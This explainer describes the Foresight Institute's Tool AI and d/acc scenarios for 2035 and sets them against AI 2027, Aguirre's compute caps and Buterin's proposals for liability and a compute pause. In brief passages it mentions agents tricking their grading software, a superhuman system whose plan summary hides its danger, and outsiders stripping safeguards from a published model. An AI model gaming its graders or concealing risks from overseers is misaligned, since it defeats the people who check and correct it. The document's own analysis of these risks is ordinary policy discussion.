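# AI Pathways: the Foresight Institute's Tool AI and d/acc scenarios

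## How the project was made and for whom

AI Pathways is a pair of scenarios about how artificial intelligence might develop by 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit research organization, which published them on 19 August 2025. In both, people get much of what they hope for from AI without racing to build a general, autonomous intelligence.

That kind of machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Most writers picture it acting on its own. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without waiting for approval of each one. A programmer might give an agent a bug report in the morning and find finished changes to the code after lunch. One scenario is about Tool AI, which is powerful, often narrow AI that assists people and leaves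 goals and decisions to them. The other is named after d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic, differential, defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people and spread power.

Petrini and Erkers use the word "scenario" to mean a detailed description of a possible future and the conditions it needs. They do not claim that either future will happen. When the Foresight Institute announced both scenarios on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, it called them "concrete starting points for critique, iteration, and stress-testing, not predictions or endorsements".

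### The Foresight Institute and Existential Hope

Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. It supports science and technology through grants, prizes, fellowships and events. AI Pathways came out of one of its programs, Existential Hope, which also runs a podcast and supports a few young scientists and entrepreneurs each year. On the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page, the staff explain that most attention goes to threats and bad outcomes, and that the program is meant to help people coordinate towards good ones.

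The name reverses "existential risk", the usual term for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Moore (2018), writing when the program's website was new, traced the name to a paper by the philosophers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt on how great disruptions in history might also make room for more happiness. Cotton-Barratt later contributed to the Tool AI scenario.

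Erkers had to improve on an earlier attempt at the same job. On 27 February 2023, she and Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, ran a workshop in San Francisco where participants sketched futures they would like to live in. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) includes six of these sketches, none longer than a page. In one, electric bicycles fly over the countryside on unlimited clean energy. In another, a "true truth system" keeps every part of society honest while technology advances at the best possible speed. The sketches include little about how to reach these futures. The flying-bicycle group named climate change and corporate control of AI as huge obstacles but didn't explain how people overcame them. Another group did propose signs to look for after ten years, including fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress.

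Duettmann and Erkers closed the 2023 report by saying that the next workshop should go deeper. AI Pathways covers fewer futures in more depth, with timelines, enabling conditions and trade-offs for each. It also moves away from relying on AGI. One of the 2023 groups imagined abundance that came from AGI and clean energy, while the 2025 scenarios start from the idea that people might get many of the same benefits without AGI.

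The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, lists AI Pathways among the sub-projects on its page *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*. Another is a worldbuilding course from February 2025, whose students also designed scenarios for 2035. They learned backcasting, which means picking a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there.

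### AI 2027 and the gap in the debate

By mid-2025 the best-known scenario about AI was the much darker *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company that uses AI agents to speed up its AI research while racing a Chinese rival. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum and soon a contributor to AI Pathways, summarized the two outcomes as utopia or total annihilation by 2030.

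People took AI 2027 seriously because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and had written a forecast in 2021 that turned out well. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated that it drew roughly a million visitors in its first few weeks, not counting videos with millions of views. The US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, while the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it a "work of fiction". Buterin's essay appeared on 10 July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted it on LessWrong the next day for others to debate. Foresight added its scenarios to that debate less than six weeks later.

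Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last, then threw the result away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of a crisis) and comments from over 100 people. They wrote the more hopeful ending after the grim one and from roughly the same premises, so superhuman AI arrives within a few years in both. Readers who doubted this would happen, or who thought society should refuse to let it, had no ending that matched their view. The team knew its story was one of many possible ones and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

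In the Foresight Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, Petrini and Erkers complained that discussion of AI futures tends to settle on a few high-profile trajectories, "often involving AGI, short timelines, or centralized control". They did not mention AI 2027, but the description fits it well. Tool AI and d/acc often came up as hypothetical alternatives, but hardly anyone had described in practical detail what living with either would involve.

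Alternatives to a fast race already existed when *AI Pathways* was released, though a reader of the announcement might think there were fewer. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) had set out five scenarios on 10 July, including one in which AI capabilities plateau. The Future of Life Institute released *Tomorrow's AI*, with 13 scenarios both good and bad, a week before *AI Pathways*. The narrower claim that Tool AI and d/acc lacked detailed portraits is easier to defend.

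The AI 2027 team later began writing hopeful futures itself. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a wish list and a road map rather than another prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's central recommendation is an international deal for a verified slowdown, which would stretch development over perhaps a decade. Even under this plan, the companies keep building towards superintelligence, but more slowly.

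### Interviews, drafts and 26 contributors

Petrini is an AI researcher and writer who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and responsible open-source development, according to the Foresight Institute's *Linda Petrini* profile. Erkers co-founded and directs Existential Hope. The two interviewed experts, wrote a report on each scenario, and put the reports through several rounds of feedback. On the project's front page, Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, they describe the people they spoke with as researchers, technologists and institutional decision-makers from fields including AI safety, economics, governance and decentralized systems.

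Thirteen people appear as contributors to each scenario, and no one appears under both. The d/acc group leans towards people who build things outside large institutions. Besides Buterin, who coined the term d/acc, it includes:

- Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, and Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, a funding platform for open-source software
- Andrew Trask of OpenMined and DeepMind and Naomi Brockwell of the Ludlow Institute, who both work on privacy
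- Soham Sankaran, whose company PopVax develops vaccines, and Marcin Jakubowski of Open Source Ecology, which publishes free designs for machines
- Molly Mackinlay of Protocol Labs and Lou de Kerhuelvez of Nodes
- Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute and Deger Turan of the forecasting site Metaculus
- Duettmann and Peterson, both from Foresight

The Tool AI group is more academic and closer to the large AI companies. Saffron Huang works at Anthropic, Joel Leibo at DeepMind and Rif A. Saurous at Google. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, Konrad Kording a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Bradley Love a cognitive scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research and Ben Reinhardt of Speculative Technologies run organizations for research that universities and companies tend to neglect. The others are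 Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Jeremy Barton of the Nano Dynamics Institute, Kristian Rönn of Lucid Computing, Cotton-Barratt, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and is affiliated with Metaculus.

Interviews and comments on drafts are a good way to get a coherent picture, because specialists raise objections that two generalist writers would miss. A vaccine developer can spot an impossible production schedule, and an economist can ask who pays. It is harder to know what the contributors thought of the finished reports. Foresight describes the scenarios as a synthesis and warns readers not to take them as anyone's endorsement, and its lists don't separate the people who gave interviews from those who commented on drafts. Splitting the contributors into two groups also had a drawback, since, going by the lists, neither group reviewed the other's scenario.

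Probabilities are beyond this method. The Foresight Institute calls each scenario plausible "given specific conditions", which leaves open how likely the conditions are. This matters more as a scenario gets more detailed, because detail makes a story easier to believe while every added requirement makes it less likely to come true. Suppose a future needs ten independent conditions and each has an 80 percent chance of holding. All ten hold together about 11 percent of the time. (Foresight did arrange for Metaculus to host forecasting questions on milestones from both scenarios.)

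Petrini and Erkers also chose their scenarios informally. They picked two that people often mention but rarely spell out. That is a sensible reason to write about them, but it doesn't show how much of the range of possible futures they cover. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations instead listed the factors that could shape AI's course and the values each could take, then looked for combinations that fit together. This method, called morphological analysis, lets readers see which futures the scenarios leave out.

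The project's experts were not a representative sample either. Duettmann runs Foresight and Peterson co-founded it. Buterin had promoted d/acc for well over a year. Aguirre had argued for Tool AI in an essay that spring, and in Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), the podcast's host summarized his warning that unchecked development of autonomous, general-purpose AI would almost inevitably lead to human replacement. After the launch, Foresight asked Aguirre on a podcast to stress-test the Tool AI scenario on incentives, liability and plausibility. He knows its weak points better than most people, but a skeptic would have tested it harder.

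Two contributors work at the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026, the institute published a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand Existential Hope (grant page, *Foresight Institute*, 2026). This was almost a year after the launch, and it is not evidence of who paid for the scenarios.

The selection of interviewees matters because Petrini and Erkers wrote in the Tool AI report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A commenter on the announcement found this surprising because only one of 39 votes in a survey he had run on the same forum went to banning AI agents. He noted that his question implied a permanent ban. Erkers replied that her interviewees mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution, and that they might have answered very differently about a future "locked in forever". The two results are therefore compatible, and neither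 comes from a representative sample. The interviews show that a group of well-informed people, many of them already sympathetic, liked the idea as a first step.

### Whom the scenarios are for

On the front page, the Foresight Institute gives each of four audiences a task. It asks people who shape policy to consider how their proposals would have to change in different plausible worlds. Someone drafting a licensing law for large AI developers, for instance, could ask whether it would still work if thousands of small groups ran capable models of their own. It asks researchers to look for questions that seem underexplored in either future, and funders to look for places where targeted support could make a difference. It asks curious citizens to compare the two futures with the one they would like to see, and to think about how they could help make that one more likely.

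Scenarios suit these tasks better than forecasts do. A policymaker can test a proposal against an unlikely world, provided the description is specific enough to show how the proposal could fail. Funders also need evidence from outside the interviews, because before they back a technology for its importance in the d/acc scenario, they have to judge whether the scenario's other conditions are achievable.

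Foresight favors the futures in its two scenarios. Its front page calls them "desirable, realistic futures", and when Erkers discussed them on a podcast in September 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) described them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI". The instructions to the four audiences end by asking which of these futures the reader would most want to help bring about and what they could do today. That question suits readers who already like one of the two, but critics, whom Foresight also invited, first have to ask whether either future could happen at all.

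## The Tool AI scenario

The argument over whether AI should stay a tool predates today's chatbots. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. He thought its researchers had overlooked a safer design, one that worked like Google Maps, which finds a good route and shows it to the driver, who can take it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky imagined a far more capable system that would calculate which action best served some goal, then explain that action and its likely results to a person. An agent would make the same calculation but carry out the action itself.

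Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied a month later. He argued that people can't check the plans of a system much smarter than they are, so they would depend on it to bring up the consequences they care about. Getting that right would take much of the same research as making an agent safe. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on LessWrong, shows why this is hard. The user would see only a summary of the plan, and the summary of a dangerous plan would list dull steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, rather than "kill all humans".

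In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would turn AI tools into agents even if the tools were perfectly safe. A company that waits for human approval at every step loses to one that doesn't. Agents would also have a technical advantage, he argued, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose which data to look at and which calculations to run, so it should learn better than a passive one.

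Eric Drexler, who co-founded Foresight, was more hopeful. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others might build and test new AI systems. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, without any single agent pursuing its own goals.

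In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly intelligent but narrow, and an auction bidding bot is autonomous but not intelligent. He thinks systems that combine two of the properties need careful management, and that nobody should build one with all three until people know how to control it. He doesn't consider tools automatically safe, but likens them to a chainsaw and systems with all three properties to a pet tiger. His test is looser than Karnofsky's, under which a self-driving car is plainly an agent. Aguirre can accept the car because it does only one job.

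### What Petrini and Erkers describe

On the project's front page, the Foresight Institute describes a world of systems that extend human abilities "without pursuing too much general or agentic intelligence". The words "too much" allow some of each, and the announcement also refers to limited agency.

Science offers the best support for the idea that such systems could provide much of what people want from AGI. Researchers struggled for decades to predict how proteins fold until DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow system, largely solved the problem. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. But some abilities are hard to isolate in a narrow system. In Clearer Thinking's podcast *AI* (2025), Aguirre granted that it would be hard to build a program that wrote good poetry but couldn't also write essays.

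A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what a tool can do in a hospital. Gommers and colleagues, who published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, followed about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most low-scoring scans went to a single radiologist. The radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests.

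Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common, though that difference could have been due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, the radiologists' reading workload fell 44 percent. This is strong evidence that a narrow system under human supervision can do better than people working alone. It doesn't show how many of the benefits of AGI such systems could provide, since screening has a clear question and an answer that doctors can eventually check.

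The trial may also show the pressure Branwen described. The hospitals saved time because the software let them drop the second reader for most women. A health service short of radiologists might then consider dropping the first reader too.

Tools would also disrupt work. One measure in the scenario is a national or regional "capital dividend fund", which owns shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pays the dividends to citizens. Petrini and Erkers evidently expect a lot of automation even without AGI, and they acknowledge that poverty would remain a problem. A reader who commented on the Foresight Institute's announcement was more optimistic, expecting the automation of office work to raise demand for physical jobs and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots could do those jobs too.

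How much a fund would pay depends on its size. A $5 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent a year would distribute $200 billion, or about $590 each for 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. A family of four would get about $2,350 a year, which would help but is far less than a wage. To pay everyone $12,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need about $102 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy.

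Alaska does better because it has few people and a lot of oil. The state's $85 billion fund pays each resident between $1,000 and $3,000 a year, according to ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*. The fund holds around $115,000 for each of Alaska's about 740,000 inhabitants, while the assumed national fund would hold less than $15,000 per person.

Petrini and Erkers call their measure "universal basic capital", but Epoch AI, a research group, uses that term for a policy in which the government gives people assets of their own. Foresight's version looks more like a government-owned sovereign wealth fund, which Epoch AI treats as a separate policy. The difference matters because a new legislature could cut a fund's payments, whereas citizens with their own shares would keep them after a change of government.

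Part of this has since reached the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026, according to the LPE Project, a law and political economy site. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, describes it as a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in stock to a fund that would distribute dividends to everyone. Raising $5 trillion this way would require the companies to be worth $10 trillion. Such a fund could work against the rest of the Tool AI scenario. If agents were more profitable than tools, every citizen would have a small financial reason to want agents, and so would the government that managed the shares.

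Progress with tools is also slower. The trade-off between safety and speed was one of the main topics when Erkers discussed the project on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Aguirre accepts in his essay that cures for many diseases would take longer to arrive without AGI, but writes that they would be of little use if unstable AI led to a global war first.

### Restraint by choice or by accident

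A world of AI tools could also come about without anyone choosing it. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, companies run out of good training data, and agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose patience, and in 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and people settle for cheaper, specialized products. Doctors cross-check the AI's recommendations, and by 2029 most people see AI as just another tool. In the other, the run succeeds and reliable agents arrive. A rival publishes a similar model with safeguards, but outsiders remove them by December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments are badly prepared because they saw the breakthrough as an isolated success.

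The first ending resembles the Tool AI scenario, but nobody in it had to give anything up. Petrini and Erkers have a harder case to make, because people in their scenario could build more autonomous systems but choose not to. An essay in the British magazine Prospect also presents the choice between AGI and AI designed as a tool as one that society has yet to make. A deliberate policy does have one advantage over a technical limit, because laws and inspectors would still be in place after a single breakthrough had removed the limit.

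AI progress has not hit the ceiling described in "Plateau", where it flattens by late 2026 even though the largest models take well over 10²⁷ operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, has kept improving. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Companies made much more progress than the "Plateau" team expected, at least one of them with much less computation, so if AI stays a tool, it will be because people decided that it should.

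### Can tools survive competition?

Aguirre largely agrees with Branwen about the market. On Clearer Thinking he said that a turn towards tools "is not going to happen by itself". The cost of computing pushes companies towards lighter, more specialized models for some jobs, but he thinks most commercial incentives favor systems that are as smart, general and autonomous as possible. He proposes changing the incentives by law. These proposals are his own, and he made them before Foresight published its scenarios.

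Day to day, his plan relies mostly on liability. Developers of systems that combine all three dangerous properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even when nobody can prove negligence. In some cases executives would be personally liable. A company could qualify for a "safe harbor", where ordinary liability rules apply, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

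Suppose an agent would earn a company $100 million more than a tool but carried a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage. If the company had to cover the damage, its expected cost would be $200 million, and the tool would be more profitable on average. But a company can't pay more than it has, so one worth $5 billion would face an expected cost of only $50 million and might well build the agent. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, which are the ones Aguirre most wants to prevent.

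Aguirre uses limits on computation as a backstop. In his 2025 essay he proposed a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation behind any model's output, more than any system had used at the time, and a separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second on running it. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies. The United States and China would both have to conclude that they couldn't control superintelligence, and then hold everyone else to the same limits. He based this arrangement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

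He returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he again argued for liability and international cooperation, along with limits on access and guardrails outside the AI system itself.

Kaplan's figures weaken the case for the training cap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than a tenth of the computation it would allow. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same level of capability. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in about two and a half years, which is the level at which Aguirre would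 have companies start reporting their computation.

Aguirre anticipated this. He cited a slower rate from image recognition, where the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and warned that a cap wouldn't stay useful for long if the same held for the most capable systems. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to police ordinary computers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post written the day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) drew the same conclusion about Plan A, the AI 2027 team's road map, which relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Kaplan was describing most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation.

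The objection doesn't rule out every limit on computation. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and his figures are about training, so they don't count against Aguirre's speed limit. That limit also addresses the problem with agents more directly. A tool that has to keep checking with its user works at the user's pace, whereas an autonomous system might run at 50 times human speed, too fast for anyone to follow.

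Governments or companies could also limit what models can do instead of how much computation they use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In response, Kaplan notes that this loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could fail to account for much of what makes a capable agent.

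### Where a tool ends

Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, gave an example that anyone could try, in which a user connects a good chatbot to their email and bank account, tells it to make money, and goes to bed. By morning it may have done 20,000 things. The model is the same one that was answering questions the day before, with only its permissions changed.

Aguirre concedes in a note to his essay that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training some models to be poor at long-term planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Neither would help much if outsiders could modify the model. In the darker "Plateau" ending, the company publishes its model but withholds the software that turns the model into an agent, and hobbyists quickly write their own.

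Drexler's collection of services also blurs the line between Tool AI and more general systems. Aguirre likes the approach and would combine many limited parts into a system that people can monitor. He admits that the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. Its safety would depend on how the parts were connected and whether people actually supervised them.

Even the mammography software did more than advise, because its scores determined how many radiologists looked at each woman's images. Strictly speaking, that is an action, and it doesn't fit well into Karnofsky's distinction. Letting the software do this was acceptable because the task was small, the researchers could count the errors, and a radiologist still saw every scan.

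A workable rule would have to account for these differences of degree. Under Aguirre's, people should stay closely involved and make the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, its developer should estimate the probability that it will fail and justify the estimate, as aircraft makers do. He hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually supply some of these guarantees, though he calls this effort very ambitious.

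The Future of Life Institute's declaration on "pro-human" AI lets people choose to delegate decisions, provided they keep the authority and capacity to understand and override the system. A programmer who reviews an agent's changes to one file could meet that condition, but the sleeper in Greenberg's example would not, because 20,000 actions are too many to review the next morning. The blurred line between tools and agents is a serious problem for an outright ban on agents, but less of one for a policy that judges how people use them.

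### A stage or a destination

The forum survey that found almost no support for banning agents is weak evidence against the scenario, because a person can use agents every day, oppose a ban and still want companies to put more effort into tools. Aguirre writes that large majorities of the general public want slower, more careful development and don't want AI that is smarter than people. Support for caution is a separate question from support for a ban or for tools, and poll respondents give up nothing by approving of it.

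Erkers thought the experts who liked Tool AI as an interim stage valued it because it kept options open. Society could still develop AGI later, after it had absorbed the tools and built institutions to manage something more powerful.

Aguirre makes the same case in his essay. If AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, rushing to get it could lose everything, and people would still get almost all of it if they waited. Suppose building AGI now had an 80 percent chance of going well and ten years of preparation would raise this to 90 percent. Waiting would be worth it as long as the delay lost less than a ninth of the total benefit. Someone with an incurable disease might reasonably put the loss higher, as might anyone who doubts that the ten years would be well spent.

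The calculation also assumes that the option stays open. Aguirre expects limits on computation to become harder to enforce as hardware gets cheaper, so a government that plans to wait ten years may be able to enforce them for only five. It would also need to know when to stop waiting. Erkers would like society to be better prepared first, and Aguirre wants deep scientific understanding and a decision that includes all of humanity. Neither condition includes a date or a way to measure whether it has been met. If governments took the requirement to include all of humanity literally, the interim stage could last about as long as a permanent ban, which almost nobody in the survey voted for.

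## The d/acc scenario

The Tool AI scenario works only if people hold back from building autonomous systems, whereas Vitalik Buterin designed d/acc for a world in which some people build them anyway. He introduced it in November 2023, in an essay that the magazine Big Think describes as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats faster technological progress as the overriding goal.

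Buterin agreed that delaying technology leads to deaths, but he didn't expect the pursuit of profit to produce the safest technologies first. He was also wary of letting a small group decide which technologies to allow. He wrote that the same methods that let OpenAI serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees would let a five-person board "maintain an iron fist over an entire country". In nine small polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to control by any one company, government or international body. The respondents were people who happened to see his posts, so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

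### The case for defense

A technology's offense-defense balance describes whether it makes attack or defense easier. Buterin's argument in *d/acc* rests on a political claim about that balance (Buterin, 2025). He argues that communities can run their own affairs when they are easy to defend, as the Swiss did in their mountains. If attacking is easier, he expects people to fight until the strongest group rules the rest. Better vaccines and more secure software would therefore protect democracy as well as lives.

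Buterin defends d/acc by considering what would happen without each of its parts. If thousands of groups develop technology quickly but neglect defense, any of them could cause a catastrophe, and somebody could use the danger to take power as everyone's protector. Central control is risky because the people in charge make mistakes too. He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He thinks slowing technology down while communities defend themselves can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but that whoever cheats will eventually get ahead.

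The "d" stands for four words. "Differential" means choosing what to speed up and in what order, so that vaccine technology, for example, is ready before the next pandemic. "Defensive" technologies are better at protecting than attacking. "Decentralized" technologies don't depend on a single operator, and "democratic" ones have rules that people can challenge. Big Think calls the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, democratic because its developers set their rules in public.

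Glen Weyl, who contributed to the d/acc scenario, doubts that "defensive" has a clear meaning. "Defensive of who, from what?" he asked in the same article. Governments can call surveillance and censorship defensive, and a company can describe its monopoly that way too. An air filter is defensive by any reasonable test, but a network of sensors that detects viruses might also reveal who was in the room. Buterin has since discussed "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) defines as systems that provide safety and coordination without removing individual freedom. That definition rules out mass surveillance more clearly than the word "defensive" does.

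Buterin would rely on cryptography for the sensors. In a short story set in 2042, he imagines a virus that could have been five times worse than Covid if it had struck twenty years earlier. Pocket testers detect it from a single breath, and thousands of people share their readings, protected by zero-knowledge proofs. These let someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. For example, a person could prove that she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is. Air filters already slow the virus, and about 60 percent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months, even though many people ignore the advice.

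Buterin estimated the effect of such measures in *My response to AI 2027*. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defenses in the airways by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He concludes that combining these methods could stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so dividing by 18 brings the number to 1 or below, and the outbreak stops growing.

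The calculation leaves little margin for error. If only half of transmission happened in places with clean air, the first factor would drop from 4 to 1.6 and the total from 18 to about 7. Each person with measles would then infect about two others, so the disease would keep spreading. Buterin expects better technology to raise all three factors, but the calculation still depends on almost everyone having it.

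### Slowing AI down if defense takes too long

People working on AI safety raised the objection Buterin found most compelling. They said the world could build all these defenses if it had fifty years to prepare, but AGI might be three years away. In his January 2025 essay, he looked for ways to slow dangerous AI without putting a small group in charge of it.

Buterin would begin with liability. Aguirre's plan for Tool AI puts it mainly on developers, whereas Buterin prefers to start with users, because they decide what an AI system does. Users who could be sued would want systems that check with them regularly. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also hold developers liable, along with the companies that offer AI as a service.

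His more unusual suggestion is to make people liable for harm an AI does with equipment it takes over from them. If an AI hacked a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would owe damages. Every laboratory and data center would have a reason to improve its security, and regulators wouldn't have to decide in advance which AI models were dangerous. The rule would be hard on small laboratories that couldn't afford good security, though insurers might help them find the worst weaknesses.

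If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an authorization every week. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could exempt an army while stopping everyone else. This matters to Buterin because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and safety laws usually exempt them.

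The pause would give three organizations a great deal of power, which is in tension with d/acc's aim of avoiding central control. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of them could shut down most of the world's large-scale AI by refusing to sign. Buterin reduces this danger by exempting consumer devices. He also sees both measures as stopgaps, since whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The pause would work only if manufacturers had been installing the chips for years before the emergency.

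### Power, food and work by 2035

Petrini and Erkers imagine everyday life under these principles. The Foresight Institute describes a future of bottom-up coordination, privacy-preserving infrastructure, and systems built for resilience on the project's front page. A reader of the institute's announcement discussed some of the scenario's proposals individually, mostly those on energy.

In the scenario, communities run microgrids, small networks of solar panels and batteries that normally connect to the main grid but can separate from it instantly and keep working during a blackout. At other times, the communities earn money by storing electricity when it is cheap, selling it when it is expensive, and charging the grid operator for helping to keep the supply stable. Software moves demand between the main grid, community batteries and electric cars. Some communities also store energy as hydrogen.

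All this depends on cheaper equipment and on new sources of income that make local power profitable. Petrini and Erkers write that the most successful projects sold services to the grid instead of trying to leave it. The reader agreed with that approach but thought batteries were still far too expensive to store several days of power.

A rough calculation shows why. If a household uses 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day and batteries cost $500 per kWh installed, three days of backup would require 90 kWh of batteries, at a cost of $45,000. Even at $100 per kWh, the household would pay $9,000. If it ran only essentials such as the refrigerator and lights, using 5 kWh a day, three days of backup would cost $7,500 at the higher price. If it kept up its normal use but had solar panels producing 20 kWh a day during the blackout, it would need only 30 kWh of batteries, which would cost $15,000 at that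 price.

Selling services to the grid helps pay for backup against short blackouts much more than against long ones. A $5,000, 10 kWh battery that charged and emptied once a day for 15 years would deliver about 55,000 kWh, at 9 cents per kWh. A 90 kWh reserve kept for one three-day blackout a year would deliver only 1,350 kWh over the same 15 years, at $33 per kWh if capacity were priced at the same rate. The owner could trade the whole reserve every day, but a blackout might then begin just after the owner had sold the power.

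The reader suggested other ways to store energy for days, such as compressing air or pumping water uphill. These are cheap mainly at large scale, so communities would have to share them. He also liked the idea of using electric cars for backup. Petrini and Erkers acknowledge that wealthy communities could afford several days of backup while poorer ones stayed vulnerable, dividing the world into the "resilient" and the "brittle".

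Microgrids were still rare in late 2025. Khalifa University (2025) reports that initial costs are high and that communities hesitate without reliable estimates of their savings. Its researchers are developing AI models that calculate how many solar panels and how large a battery suit the local weather. The US Department of Energy's *Microgrids R&D Strategic Plan* recommends microgrids for places such as hospitals and military bases, where even a short blackout can do enough damage to justify the cost.

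The department also lists small modular reactors among the possible power sources. The d/acc scenario includes even smaller micro-reactors, which the reader thought might suit isolated parts of Alaska that now ship in diesel. He expected them to struggle to compete with ordinary bulk power elsewhere, but the rest of the energy scenario could work without them.

Food is a bigger problem. The scenario has local container farms and seed co-ops that supplement large-scale agriculture and guarantee a basic supply. The reader pointed out that growing plants under artificial light is very inefficient. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories, or 2.3 kWh, a day. If the lamps and plants turned 2 percent of the electricity into food energy, feeding one person would take about 116 kWh a day, almost four times what the household in the battery example uses. Container farms could supply fresh greens, but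 they would be a poor source of basic calories, especially in a blackout. Seed co-ops make more sense because farmers can plant the seeds outdoors.

Scientists in the scenario divide their time between universities, companies, open-source projects and prediction markets, where people bet on whether a result will hold up. Losing one job or grant would do less harm to their careers. The reader thought most scientists would rather specialize. They could still do so if different people took different routes. One vaccine researcher might stay at a university while another made a living from open designs, provided someone paid for them.

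### Can defenders keep up?

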